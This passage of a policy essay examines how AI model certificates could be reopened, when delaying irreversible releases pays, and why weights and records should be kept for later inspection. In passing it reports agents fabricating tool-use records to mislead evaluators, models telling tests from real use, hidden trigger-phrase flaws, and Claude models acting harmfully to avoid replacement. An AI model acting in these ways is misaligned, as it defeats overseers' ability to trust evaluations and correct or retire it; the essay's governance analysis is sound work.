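Each component scores 1 if it is present and well documented, and 0 if not. For a deployment *d* with scores *v*₁ to *v*₆, the overall result is the lowest of them:

VC(*d*) = min(*v*₁(*d*), …, *v*₆(*d*)).

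A single zero therefore blocks approval, and even excellent monitoring cannot make up for the lack of an appeal. If every value is one, the authorities may consider the deployment but do not have to approve it.

This standard would protect the clinics from irrelevant discoveries. Suppose a new tool reveals that their model can write working malware. If their software lets the model return only one of four urgency levels, the finding is irrelevant to the approved use. The same finding might be decisive for a general-purpose chatbot, because users can ask it for almost anything. Konrad and colleagues reply that a general-purpose model can still be deployed for limited uses, with a business responsible for each. That works for a clinic or a bank, but a company that offers a chatbot to the public has chosen a use with almost no limits, so most findings about the model will be relevant to it.

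Konrad and colleagues also cite a clinical experiment that found a 53-percentage-point gap between detecting information about a hazard inside a model and the model's output behaviour. They conclude that understanding a model is not enough to correct it. But the gap is also a reason to inspect a model's internals, since an examiner who saw only the outputs would not have known how much information about the hazard the model contained.

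Verification Coverage is a demanding standard, and it does not make approvals permanent. Konrad and colleagues rated how well existing rules in medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice cover its six components, and every field had at least one low score. Medicine's low score was for monitoring, because documents for only 62 of 692 FDA-approved AI devices (9%) included a prospective study of performance after release. If a low rating counts as a zero, deployments in all five fields would need more than the rules now provide. Since revocation readiness is one of the six components, a regulator would also have to decide what would end an approval before granting it.

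### Putting a number on the failure rate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want certificates to state how often a system may fail. The regulator would first publish δ, the highest acceptable probability of failure, and ε, which defines the range of inputs the certificate covers, such as how much glare or noise a car's camera may have to handle. The developer would then estimate the failure rate with two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which need only the model's inputs and outputs.

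For a braking system that must recognise pedestrians, RoMA works as follows:

1. The tester takes a picture that the network classifies correctly and makes many random variations of it within ε.
2. For each variation, the tester records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer.
3. A standard statistical check, the Anderson-Darling test, shows whether these figures fit a normal distribution (a bell curve). If they do not, the tester tries to reshape them with a mathematical transformation.
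4. From the fitted curve, the tester calculates how often a random variation would push a wrong answer past a set level of confidence.

gRoMA repeats the procedure on a random sample of pictures and averages the results. It then adds a margin for sampling error from a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. With *n* pictures and an accepted chance α that the margin is too small, the margin is √(ln(1/α) / 2*n*). The system passes if the average plus the margin is no higher than δ. Anyone can repeat the test with the same δ and ε, and the result will either support the certificate or defeat it.

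Some evidence suggests that the estimates are accurate. RoMA came within 1% of the true probabilities on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, which are small enough for an exact calculation. It took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. But an error of one percentage point is ten million times the failure rate in Levy and Perl's example, which is aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

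The margin creates a bigger difficulty at such low rates. Here is the smallest sample that could pass at 99% confidence, even if the average failure rate in the sample were zero:

| Failure rate to certify (δ) | Pictures needed | Time at a million pictures a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 23,000 | Less than a second |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.3 million | About 2 seconds |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 trillion | 27 days |
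| 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion billion | 73,000 years |

Each picture also needs its own batch of variations. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative, and other methods need far less data. If a tester counted failures, 4.6 billion independent trials with none would support a failure rate of one in a billion. Running that many trials might be possible in a simulator but probably not on the road.

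Testers cannot safely use the bell curve to estimate failures this rare, although it is meant to let them do so from small samples. On a normal distribution, a one-in-a-billion result lies about six standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 1,000 samples usually lies only a little over three. The tester would be relying on a part of the curve with no observations. The braking system is also only an illustration, and Levy and Perl leave certifying a real one to future work.

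The formal guarantee may also not apply to language models. When researchers added random typing errors to text, the confidence figures often failed the normality test that the guarantee depends on, even after the transformation. The estimates were still close, at 94.44% and 93.94% against true values of 94.61% and 93.84%. Levy and Perl suggest testing a different kind of variation that usually gives normal figures, such as replacing words with others of similar meaning. That would not suit the clinics, because patients in pain make typing errors.

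The method is more promising for less extreme limits. A regulator might reasonably certify that a narrow image classifier fails less than once in a thousand ordinary variations, and a new theory about the network's internal workings would not change that result. The certificate would not cover attacks, because RoMA treats failures as random, while an attacker deliberately searches for an input that causes one.

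### Flaws that behavioural tests miss

Random testing is also bad at finding narrow flaws. If one input in ten million triggers a dangerous response, a million random tests have less than a 10% chance of including such an input. Levy and Perl concede that an unsafe system could get a certificate for this reason.

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove a more general result. In the clinics' case, two versions of the message-sorting model could be identical except that one gives great weight to a certain phrase. If the phrase never appears in the test messages, both versions give the same answers with the same confidence, so they have the same accuracy and score the same on every other measure of their answers. When patients start using the phrase, the version that gives it great weight begins to rank emergencies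 as routine. No statistic calculated from the original test answers could have distinguished the two versions, so a check of those answers that flags 5% of sound models would also flag the flawed version 5% of the time.

The phrase does not have to be completely absent. In a numerical check, Shakhovska and colleagues let the hidden feature vary slightly in the test data. The models still differed by less than half a percentage point on one standard measure of their predictions, but by about 0.4 on a 0-to-1 measure of how they reached their answers.

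The proof shows that such pairs of models can exist, but it does not show that deployed models often contain flaws like this. It also applies only to the inputs that the testers chose. A red team that tried the phrase would expose the flaw without looking inside the model. Access to the weights does not guarantee finding the flaw either, because a large model responds to countless rare phrases and an inspector would still have to work out which responses are harmful. The theorem does show that a good score on sampled inputs is not proof that a model has no dormant flaw.

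Test inputs can also differ from real use in ways that the model notices. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one transcript from a test and one from real use, could tell them apart about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that can do this may not behave worse when it believes the situation is real, but if it does, a larger sample of test conversations will not help detect it, because they are all tests. Minor changes in syntax can also affect behavior. In research cited by Levy and Perl, such changes switched leading language models between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time.

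Even the record of a test may be unreliable. Depp recounts that in the OpenAI incident that METR and Redwood Research investigated, some of the AI agents looked into altering the evidence that evaluators would inspect. The investigators found that about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed contained some fabricated records of tool use. An evaluator who certified a model based on such transcripts could be wrong about what it had done in the test, let alone what it would do afterwards.

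Supporters of behavioural certificates have a partial answer, which is to enforce the limits of the approved use. Levy and Perl would add a monitor that detects inputs outside the certified range and switches the system to a safe fallback. The clinics, for example, could send any unusual message to a nurse. This would catch many unexpected inputs, but not a trigger phrase that looks ordinary.

### Which exceptions a better tool would meet

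Suppose the clinics' model was certified in 2026, and in 2029 a new tool leads evaluators to such a phrase. They confirm that the phrase makes the model rank emergencies as routine. The effect of this discovery depends on which kind of finality protects the 2026 decision.

A family that had sued the clinics over a delayed emergency and lost in 2027 would probably be too late. Their evidence passes the diligence test, because nobody could have used a tool that did not exist, but it misses the one-year deadline. The catchall would not help them, because the Supreme Court reserves it for reasons that the specific grounds do not cover, and new evidence is one of those grounds. A one-year limit may suit a missing witness or a lost document, but it works much less well when a better scientific test takes several years to develop.

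Courts are more flexible about orders that govern future conduct. Rule 60(b) also allows relief when continuing to apply a judgment would no longer be fair, and the one-year limit does not cover that ground. A certificate is more like such an order than like an award of damages, because it keeps permitting the same conduct until it ends. The strictest protection for court judgments is therefore a weak precedent for leaving a flawed model in service.

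Under the device rules, the FDA could consider the new finding directly. A manufacturer must tell the FDA about new studies of its device if it knows or reasonably should know of them. The agency can withdraw approval because of new data, and it must do so if it finds the device unsafe or ineffective under the conditions on the label. It keeps this power even though the *Riegel* decision stops most juries from second-guessing an approval.

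The backfit rule has exceptions for the most serious findings. The NRC does not have to weigh costs and benefits if a change is needed to bring a plant into compliance with its licence or existing rules, or to provide adequate protection of the public. If the change is needed for adequate protection, the NRC must order it. It still has to document its reasons, but in an emergency it can do so after acting. The cost test also does not apply when the NRC redefines what level of protection is adequate.

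An AI regulator could borrow this structure. Suppose the clinics receive 20 million messages a year, of which 400,000 describe emergencies, and the flaw causes a dangerous delay in one emergency in 10,000, or 40 a year. If the certificate allowed no more than one such error in 100,000 emergencies, the model is in breach, and the regulator can demand a correction without a cost analysis. If it allowed one in 1,000, this flaw alone does not put the model in breach, and the regulator has to show that preventing the 40 delays justifies the cost to the clinics and their patients. A suspicious pattern of internal activity that nobody had connected to any error would justify more testing, but it would not meet either exception.

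All of this depends on the certificate stating an acceptable failure rate. Levy and Perl observe that no major jurisdiction has yet set one for high-risk AI. Without one, the developer and the regulator would have to argue about what counts as adequate protection after the flaw was found, when each already knew which answer favored it.

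## The case for waiting when a release cannot be undone

A regulator that distrusts its own inspection tools can decline to give a verdict and keep a model off the market until somebody can tell whether it is safe. If most models are sound, most of this waiting achieves nothing, so the policy needs a strong justification. The best one is that some releases are permanent. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off when a better tool exposes a flaw, so an early release risks only the harm done before then. Once a company has published the weights, it can't withdraw them, so the release risks all the harm the flaw will ever do.

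### When waiting pays

Suppose a year's use of a model is worth 10 units, and there is a 5% chance that the model has a serious flaw that today's tools cannot find and that would eventually do 400 units of harm. Suppose also that a tool due in a year will catch 80% of such flaws.

If the developer publishes the weights now, the expected harm is 20 (5% of 400). If it waits a year and publishes only if the new tool finds nothing, the expected harm is 4, because the tool still misses one flaw in five. The developer should wait, since waiting reduces the expected harm by 16 and only 10 is lost to the delay.

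Now suppose the developer can withdraw the model when the tool exposes the flaw, by which time a quarter of the harm will have happened. The tool finds the flaw four times in five, so a flawed model usually does 100 of harm, but it does the full 400 when the tool misses the flaw. The average is 160, and with a 5% chance that the model is flawed, the expected harm is 8. Waiting would still reduce that to 4, but the reduction is too small to justify giving up 10.

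| | Expected harm, release now | Expected harm, wait a year | Saved by waiting | Use lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release is permanent | 20 | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| Developer can withdraw after a year | 8 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

In general, let *p* be the chance of a flaw, *L* its full cost, *d* the share of flaws that the later tool catches, *f* the share of the harm that withdrawal comes too late to prevent, and *B* the value of the use lost. Waiting pays if

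*p* × *d* × *f* × *L* > *B*.

For a permanent release *f* is 1. With the other numbers above, waiting pays whenever *f* is more than 62.5%.

The other assumptions matter as much. Even for a permanent release, waiting is worse than releasing now if the chance of a flaw is below about 3%, if the new tool catches fewer than half of the flaws, or if it takes more than 19 months to arrive. For a model that the developer can withdraw, waiting is better if the harm from the flaw would exceed 1,000. Nobody knows these numbers for a real model, and the arrival date of a tool that doesn't exist yet may be the hardest to guess. The example also leaves out false alarms, which weaken the case for waiting because the developer might permanently hold back a sound model. It also averages harms, which few people would accept if the flaw could kill thousands.

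A developer can also host the model for the first year and publish the weights only if the new tool finds nothing. The expected harm is again 8, which is 4 more than if the developer had waited. Hosting first is better than waiting if a year of hosted use is worth more than 4. The example therefore supports delaying the publication of weights much more strongly than it supports withholding the model entirely.

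### Switching off a hosted model

Withdrawing a model is harder than it sounds, even for a company that controls every copy. The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024 and retired to make way for newer models, not because it had failed an inspection.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, removing the older model for most users. Users protested within hours, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, about two weeks later. By then only 0.1% of users chose it each day.

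Software developers, who reach the models through a separate interface, had longer. OpenAI gave them three months' notice before it removed the version called chatgpt-4o-latest on 17 February, according to its *Deprecations* page. Other versions followed different schedules, and Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, notes that some customised chatbots kept GPT-4o for longer. A regulator ordering a withdrawal would therefore have to name every version and every product, or the flawed model could remain in service under another name.

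*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from nine days of the August protest over the loss of an old model. About 13% described relying on the model, mostly for work, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One creative professional said losing it without notice was a huge blow to business. Lai found that removing users' choice helped turn private grievances into a campaign about users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are better evidence about the protesters than about ordinary users. Shortly before the model's final retirement, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described users who went beyond protest and tried to recreate the model for themselves.

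Suppose similar resistance delays a safety withdrawal by six months, and the flaw does a quarter of its harm each year. The share of harm done before withdrawal rises from 25% to 37.5%, so waiting would save 6 instead of 4, which is still less than 10. The delay would have to reach 18 months for the saving to equal 10.

But this calculation assumes that the flaw and the resistance are unrelated. GPT-4o's best-known fault was sycophancy, which may itself make people attached to a model. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's view that the model had shaped its users' behaviour in ways that made it harder to retire. If so, a flaw of this kind is more dangerous than its immediate harm suggests, because it also slows withdrawal.

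Restrictions still provoke some of this conflict, but less. OpenAI dealt with the sycophancy in April 2025 by restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, so users still had a working model. That September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. According to Wu, the switching became part of the users' grievance. But it showed that a company can remove a model from its riskiest conversations while keeping it available for the rest.

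### Copies that nobody can recall

A release cannot be undone once the model's weights are public. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, concluded in 2024 that it may be impossible to remove a capability completely once it appears in an open-weight model. Restrictions therefore work best before release. A government could still order websites to stop offering the weights, which would prevent some new downloads.

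How much a late warning helps depends on the flaw. If an open-weight model gives dangerous medical advice, a hospital that hears about the problem has good reason to replace it. If the model can help someone break into computer networks, the people most likely to misuse it will keep their copies, and the warning may attract more of them. For the second kind of flaw, *f* is close to 1 whatever the regulator does.

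NTIA nevertheless decided against restrictions at the time, because it found too little evidence that open weights added enough risk to justify them. It recommended watching the strongest closed models for signs of what open ones would soon be able to do. NTIA calls the lag between the two the "policymaking runway". A regulator could use that time to run new inspection tools on a closed model before an open one with similar abilities appears. The results would not carry over exactly, since the open model would have different weights and perhaps different flaws.

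If a hosted model is stolen, nobody can fully recall it. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that AI companies' security is too weak to keep out nation states, and that a rule about deployment doesn't fix this. A thief can copy a model while its developer waits for a better inspection tool. In the worst case, the public goes without the model for a year and the thief still uses it to cause harm. A developer that holds back a dangerous model should therefore use part of the delay to protect it from theft.

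### Powers to order a withdrawal

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it (Article 93), and to fine a provider that refuses. National authorities can require the withdrawal or recall of an AI system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights (Article 79). These powers are broader than the Act's rules on certificates because they apply even if no certificate was issued. They still bind only companies and people the authorities can identify, which excludes anonymous downloaders.

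The US government's powers are less clear. The Commerce Department's shutdown order of June 2026 shows that the government can act against hosted models. NTIA named the Export Administration Act as one possible legal basis for restricting open weights, but it did not examine the question in detail and said that any restriction would need constitutional analysis.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants Congress to go further. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, quotes his proposal that the government should be able to block commercial releases, as well as training or use inside a company, if they present an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei would require a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgments while the science of risk assessment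 is so weak. A law meant to deal with late discoveries would also need to let the government reverse a release as well as block one.

### Proposals to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues for delay now because current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight." He believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Slowing down made little sense in 2023, he says, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones.

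The essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation that includes a "speed limit" on AI models improving their successors. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Unlike the delay in the worked example, this one would still let the company sell the model during those 60 days, and it would end on a set date whether or not anyone had a better inspection tool. But it does apply to a step that is hard to undo, because if a flawed model helps design and train its successor, switching off the first model does not remove its influence on the second.

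Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models, and that the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) adds that the company is moving more than 100 employees from model-building teams to alignment, security and related work, where dozens had already moved. This work could produce better inspection tools sooner, which waiting alone does not guarantee.

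Two sets of estimates suggest that the waiting periods would delay advanced AI by months at most. Both use modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not independent. Lifland estimated the delay to two stages of automation. Gould and Bostock estimated the delay to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026).

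| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The proposal gains little time because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures are the middle of a very wide range, and he generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. By these estimates, the proposal gains far less than the year or two Amodei hoped for. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, scathingly compares the 14-day version to a driver slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near a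 cliff.

Other proposals would slow research more. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the rapid self-improvement of AI by a year. Westover suggests barring companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research.

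Westover prefers limits like these to a rule that a company must make a convincing safety case before it deploys a model. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make such a case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He expects auditors under commercial pressure to accept weak arguments and approve dangerous models. He also sees a risk that strict auditors would hold models back for too long.

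A policy of waiting until inspection tools are good enough could turn a temporary delay into a permanent ban that nobody decided to impose. This is a serious problem, but a regulator could reduce it by stating in advance what "good enough" means, for instance that a validated tool must find 80% of the flaws that researchers have planted in comparable models. The regulator should also set a date for reconsidering the policy if no tool has met the standard.

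### How long the tools might take

The example assumed that the new tool would take one year. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, cites a 2025 estimate from Amodei that reliably understanding the inside of a model could take 5 to 10 years. If each year of waiting loses 10, a five-year wait loses 50, far more than the 16 it would save. Such a wait would be worthwhile only if the chance of a flaw were above 15%, instead of 5%.

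Regulators may not need a full understanding of the model. A tool that catches most flaws of one dangerous kind may be enough, and it could arrive much sooner. It is still worth paying to speed up the research. If funding meant the tool arrived in one year instead of five, it would save 40 for every model that would otherwise have waited.

The memo proposes federal grants, prizes and tax credits for interpretability research. It also proposes that government agencies work with AI companies and researchers to attack models and study the weaknesses they find, and that agencies favour more interpretable systems when they buy AI. Such a preference requires a way to rank models by how well people understand them, which is difficult at present, according to the memo. The memo warns that without faster progress, policymakers will have to choose between deploying powerful systems they don't understand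 and falling behind.

### The cost of waiting, and who else waits

The 10 lost by waiting in the example may include people's lives. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to speed up medical research greatly. Justice Scalia's point about juries also applies to regulators. They see the patients a flawed model harms but not those a delayed one would have helped, which can make them too cautious. But the size of the loss depends on what people use in the meantime. If last year's model is nearly as good, a year without the new one may lose 2 instead of 10, and then waiting is better even for the model that the developer could withdraw.

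Rivals who release anyway reduce the benefit of waiting. If another company's open-weight model would cause half the harm regardless, a year's delay prevents 8 in harm instead of 16, which no longer justifies losing 10 by waiting. But that loss shrinks too, because customers can use the rival's model. NTIA notes that the effect of restricting open weights depends heavily on whether other countries adopt similar restrictions.

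For the United States, this argument is mostly about China. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks halting progress and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder. Westover estimates the American lead at several months, which is enough for the waiting period Amodei proposes but not for a wait of several years. Lifland therefore wants an international agreement.

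In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in partial reply that slowing frontier development in the US would also slow Chinese companies, which learn from American models by training on their outputs and may steal American methods. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Both replies are more convincing for a delay of months than for one of years.

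The most awkward objection to waiting is that it may delay the new inspection tools. NTIA opposed an immediate ban on releasing open weights partly because a ban would limit evidence gathering. Outside researchers need models to study, and ordinary users find faults that no tester thought to look for. If holding models back meant the new tool took two years instead of one, waiting would lose 20 and save only 16, even for a release that cannot be undone.

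Researchers can study a model without a public release if the developer gives them the weights under secure conditions or lets them work inside the company. That might be enough for interpretability research, which does not need millions of users. It would be less suited to finding faults that emerge only in long relationships with users, as some of GPT-4o's did. A hosted release to a limited number of people would provide much of the evidence about such faults, and the developer could still switch the model off.

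## The case for keeping model weights and records for later inspection

Suppose the clinics replace their message-sorting model in 2029. Two years later, researchers publish a tool that finds hidden trigger phrases, and a family asks whether such a phrase made the old model rank their daughter's emergency as routine. If the developer kept the weights, evaluators can probably find out within weeks. Otherwise, nobody can confirm or overturn the original certificate.

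Sports authorities store athletes' doping samples so they can retest them when better methods exist, and developers could store old models and their records for the same reason. Keeping them does not oblige anyone to reopen a verdict, so even people who want approvals to stand can accept it.

Inspecting a model can still be useful after people stop using it. Developers often build a new model on an older one or train it on an older one's outputs, so a flaw in a retired model is a good reason to test its successors. People the retired model harmed may also still have claims.

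### What to keep

The essay *Model weight preservation* treats "weights" as shorthand for everything that defines a model, including its architecture and the code that runs it. An inspector who wants to know what users experienced needs more than that:

| What the developer keeps | What a later inspector can do with it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Try new prompts, study internal activity, or retrain a copy to reveal hidden abilities |
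| Serving code and settings | Run the weights as the developer ran them |
| System prompts (standing instructions that come before each conversation) | Reproduce the behaviour that users saw |
| Safeguards, such as filters and monitors | Find out whether a harmful answer would have reached anyone |
| Test transcripts and test code | See what the first testers tried, and look for signs they overlooked |
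| Usage logs | Trace a harm to a conversation and estimate how often the flaw appeared |
| A fingerprint of each deployed version | Check that the stored file is the one the certificate names |

An inspector with only the weights of the clinics' model might discover that it could write malware but not know that the clinics' software would never have passed any on. Test transcripts are useful even without the model. Anthropic, for example, has already searched old transcripts for behaviour it had missed.

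The developer also has to keep the right version. The EU code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), notes that one model may have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. A flaw in one version may be absent from another with the same public name.

Developers should keep models that failed their safety tests as well as those that passed. If they keep only the models that passed, regulators can later use better tools to find flaws that the old tests missed, but not to find sound models that the old tests rejected.

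An archive like this would also help regulators estimate how often a pass is wrong. Suppose evaluators run a new tool on 40 archived models that passed, and they confirm serious flaws in two. That suggests a rate of 5%, although with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 17%. Frontier models are few, so each deletion makes the estimate noticeably less precise. Deletions also bias the estimate if developers are quicker to delete the models they have doubts about.

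### Anthropic's promise and OpenAI's hard drive

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or deploys for significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains the promise by listing the drawbacks of retiring models. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other recourse. Some users value a particular model, researchers still have much to learn from old ones, and models might conceivably have interests of their own.

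Checking old safety verdicts is not on the list, though research on past models could include it. The promise would serve that purpose fairly well, but it does not cover a model that Anthropic tested, found unsafe and never used. It also does not mention logs or system prompts, and it gives outsiders no way to check that the files still exist.

Anthropic also promised to write a report on each model at retirement and to interview the model about its development and use. The report could easily list the flaws people found after release. The interview is much weaker evidence because, as Anthropic acknowledges, a model's answers depend on the context and on whether it trusts the interviewer.

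Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chat service, and to developers on request, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Outside researchers can therefore still test it with new black-box methods. Anthropic does not promise this for other models, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. An archive avoids most of that cost, since a stored model needs computing power only when somebody inspects it.

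OpenAI has been less specific. LatestLY reported that when the company retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT in 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that it would keep the weights "on a special hard drive" for future historians. His post was about one model and did not set a policy. OpenAI tells developers that after "shutdown" a model no longer accepts requests through the standard interface. This definition leaves open whether the company keeps the weights.

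Inspectors can almost always find a copy of an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released. However, the public copy does not come with system prompts or logs, and many of the people who ran the model will have altered it.

Another reason to keep old models is unrelated to certification. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes that companies promise to compensate AIs that give up something to help humans. The companies would save the weights, and ideally the prompts and conversations, so that they could later work out what they owed.

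### Proving that the file still exists

A developer could quietly delete a retired model, and outsiders would have no way of knowing. Cryptographers have a method for this problem called a proof of retrievability, which shows that someone still holds a file without handing it over. For an AI model it could work like this:

1. The developer cuts the file into blocks and adds spare blocks calculated from the others, so that any 90% of the blocks are enough to rebuild the whole file.
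2. It calculates a fingerprint of the result, which is a short number that changes if even one weight changes. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. The developer enters the number in a public register.
3. Every few months, an outsider picks 100 blocks at random and sends the developer a question that it can answer only if it has them.
4. The developer calculates a short reply, and the outsider checks it against the register. In the better versions of the method, the reply reveals nothing about the weights.

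The random questions are necessary because a developer could delete the file and keep only the fingerprint. A developer that has lost less than a tenth of the blocks can still rebuild the file. If it has lost more, the chance that it still has all 100 randomly chosen blocks is less than 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000.

But the method cannot show that the registered file is the model people used. A developer could register a file of zeros, or a safer version of the model, and pass every check for thirty years. An outsider has to verify that the file matches the product, and can do so in several ways.

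The most reliable method is for an auditor to calculate the fingerprint from the machines that serve the public, on the day the model goes into service and after each update. Some secure chips can also sign a statement identifying the file they have loaded, which would spare the auditor repeated visits.

Without either, a later inspector can replay logged conversations through the stored model and check whether it assigns a high probability to the logged answers. The wording may not match exactly, because different hardware rounds numbers differently. This check would immediately expose a file of zeros. It would probably not expose a version in which the developer had removed the effect of one trigger phrase, because both versions would respond the same way in every conversation without the phrase. To detect that change, the inspector would need genuine logs that include the phrase.

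Registering the fingerprint on the first day is therefore important, because a developer that doesn't yet know about a flaw has no reason to register a different file and cannot substitute a cleaner one after a new tool reveals the flaw. A developer that already knows about the flaw could still register a different file.

### Putting a copy in escrow

A developer can prove that it has retained a file and still refuse to let anyone inspect it. Escrow addresses this problem because an independent keeper holds a copy and releases it under conditions that everyone agreed to beforehand.

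On the day of certification, the developer encrypts the weights, serving code and prompts, and an auditor checks that they match the deployed version. The keeper stores the encrypted files. The developer, the regulator and the keeper each receive one part of the key, and any two parts can unlock the files. The agreement sets the conditions for unlocking them, such as a court order or results from a validated new tool that cast doubt on the certificate. Evaluators then run the model on isolated machines, keep the results and delete their working copy.

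With this arrangement, the developer cannot block an inspection that the regulator and the keeper both support, and a thief who breaks into the keeper's vault gets only encrypted files. The agreement could also allow wider release at a set point, such as when public models have matched the stored model in every dangerous ability. Outside researchers could then check the developer's original test results.

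Unlike a proof of retention, escrow creates another copy that must be protected. A regulator could start with proofs for most models and require escrow where the developer is financially weak or a dispute is likely.

### What retention costs

Storing a large model's files costs a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years including spare copies, according to a published estimate. That is well under 0.1% of the cost of training the model. *Model weight preservation* reports a similar figure of under $100 a year for one copy, though its author got that figure by asking three AI models.

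These estimates cover only the weights, and usage logs can take up far more space. A chatbot that handles a billion messages a day, at two kilobytes each, produces about 730 terabytes of text in a year. At two cents per gigabyte per month, storing one year's logs costs about $175,000 annually, roughly 500 times as much as storing the weights. A company with that many users can afford this, but privacy is a greater obstacle than cost.

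The estimates also leave out guards, auditors and the work of keeping an old model usable. In fifteen years, the chips it ran on may be scarce and people may have stopped maintaining the software it needs, so a file can pass every proof of retention and still be useless. The keeper should therefore load the model every few years, ask it a fixed set of questions and compare its answers with the original ones.

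At the $100,000 assumed earlier, a single retest costs ten times as much as storing a model for thirty years. But the developer has to pay for storage now, before anyone knows which models will matter, and for a retest only if somebody has a reason to run one. If there is at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that a stored model will settle a question worth more than $10 million, storing it is worth the $10,000.

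### What the law makes developers keep

The main laws on frontier AI require developers to keep documents, but none requires them to keep model weights. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from the safety documents they publish if they keep the redacted information for five years. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same rule. The governor signed the final version in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

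The rule covers very little because the published documents contain only summaries of the developer's risk assessments. The developer has to keep whatever it redacts from a summary, but not the test transcripts the summary is based on. If it redacts nothing, the rule does not apply.

New York came close to adopting a much better record-keeping rule. An earlier draft from the New York State Senate would have made developers keep records of specific tests and their results for as long as the model was in service plus five years. The records would have had to be detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The final text dropped this requirement.

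The final act also does not include failing to keep the blacked-out information among the violations for which the state can fine a large developer. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own published safety framework, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, so a promise to retain weights would be enforceable if the developer put it in its framework. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a new state office can add reporting and publication requirements. A duty to store weights is neither, so New York would probably need new legislation to impose one.

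The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep its technical documentation for ten years (Article 18) and its automatically generated logs for at least six months (Article 19). For general-purpose models, the code of practice requires signatories to keep descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for ten years. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that signatories must also protect their documentation from unintended changes.

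| Law or code | What the developer must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Information blacked out of published safety documents | 5 years |
| New York, earlier draft | Safety protocol, audit reports and repeatable test records | Time in service plus 5 years |
| New York, final RAISE Act | Information blacked out of published safety documents | 5 years |
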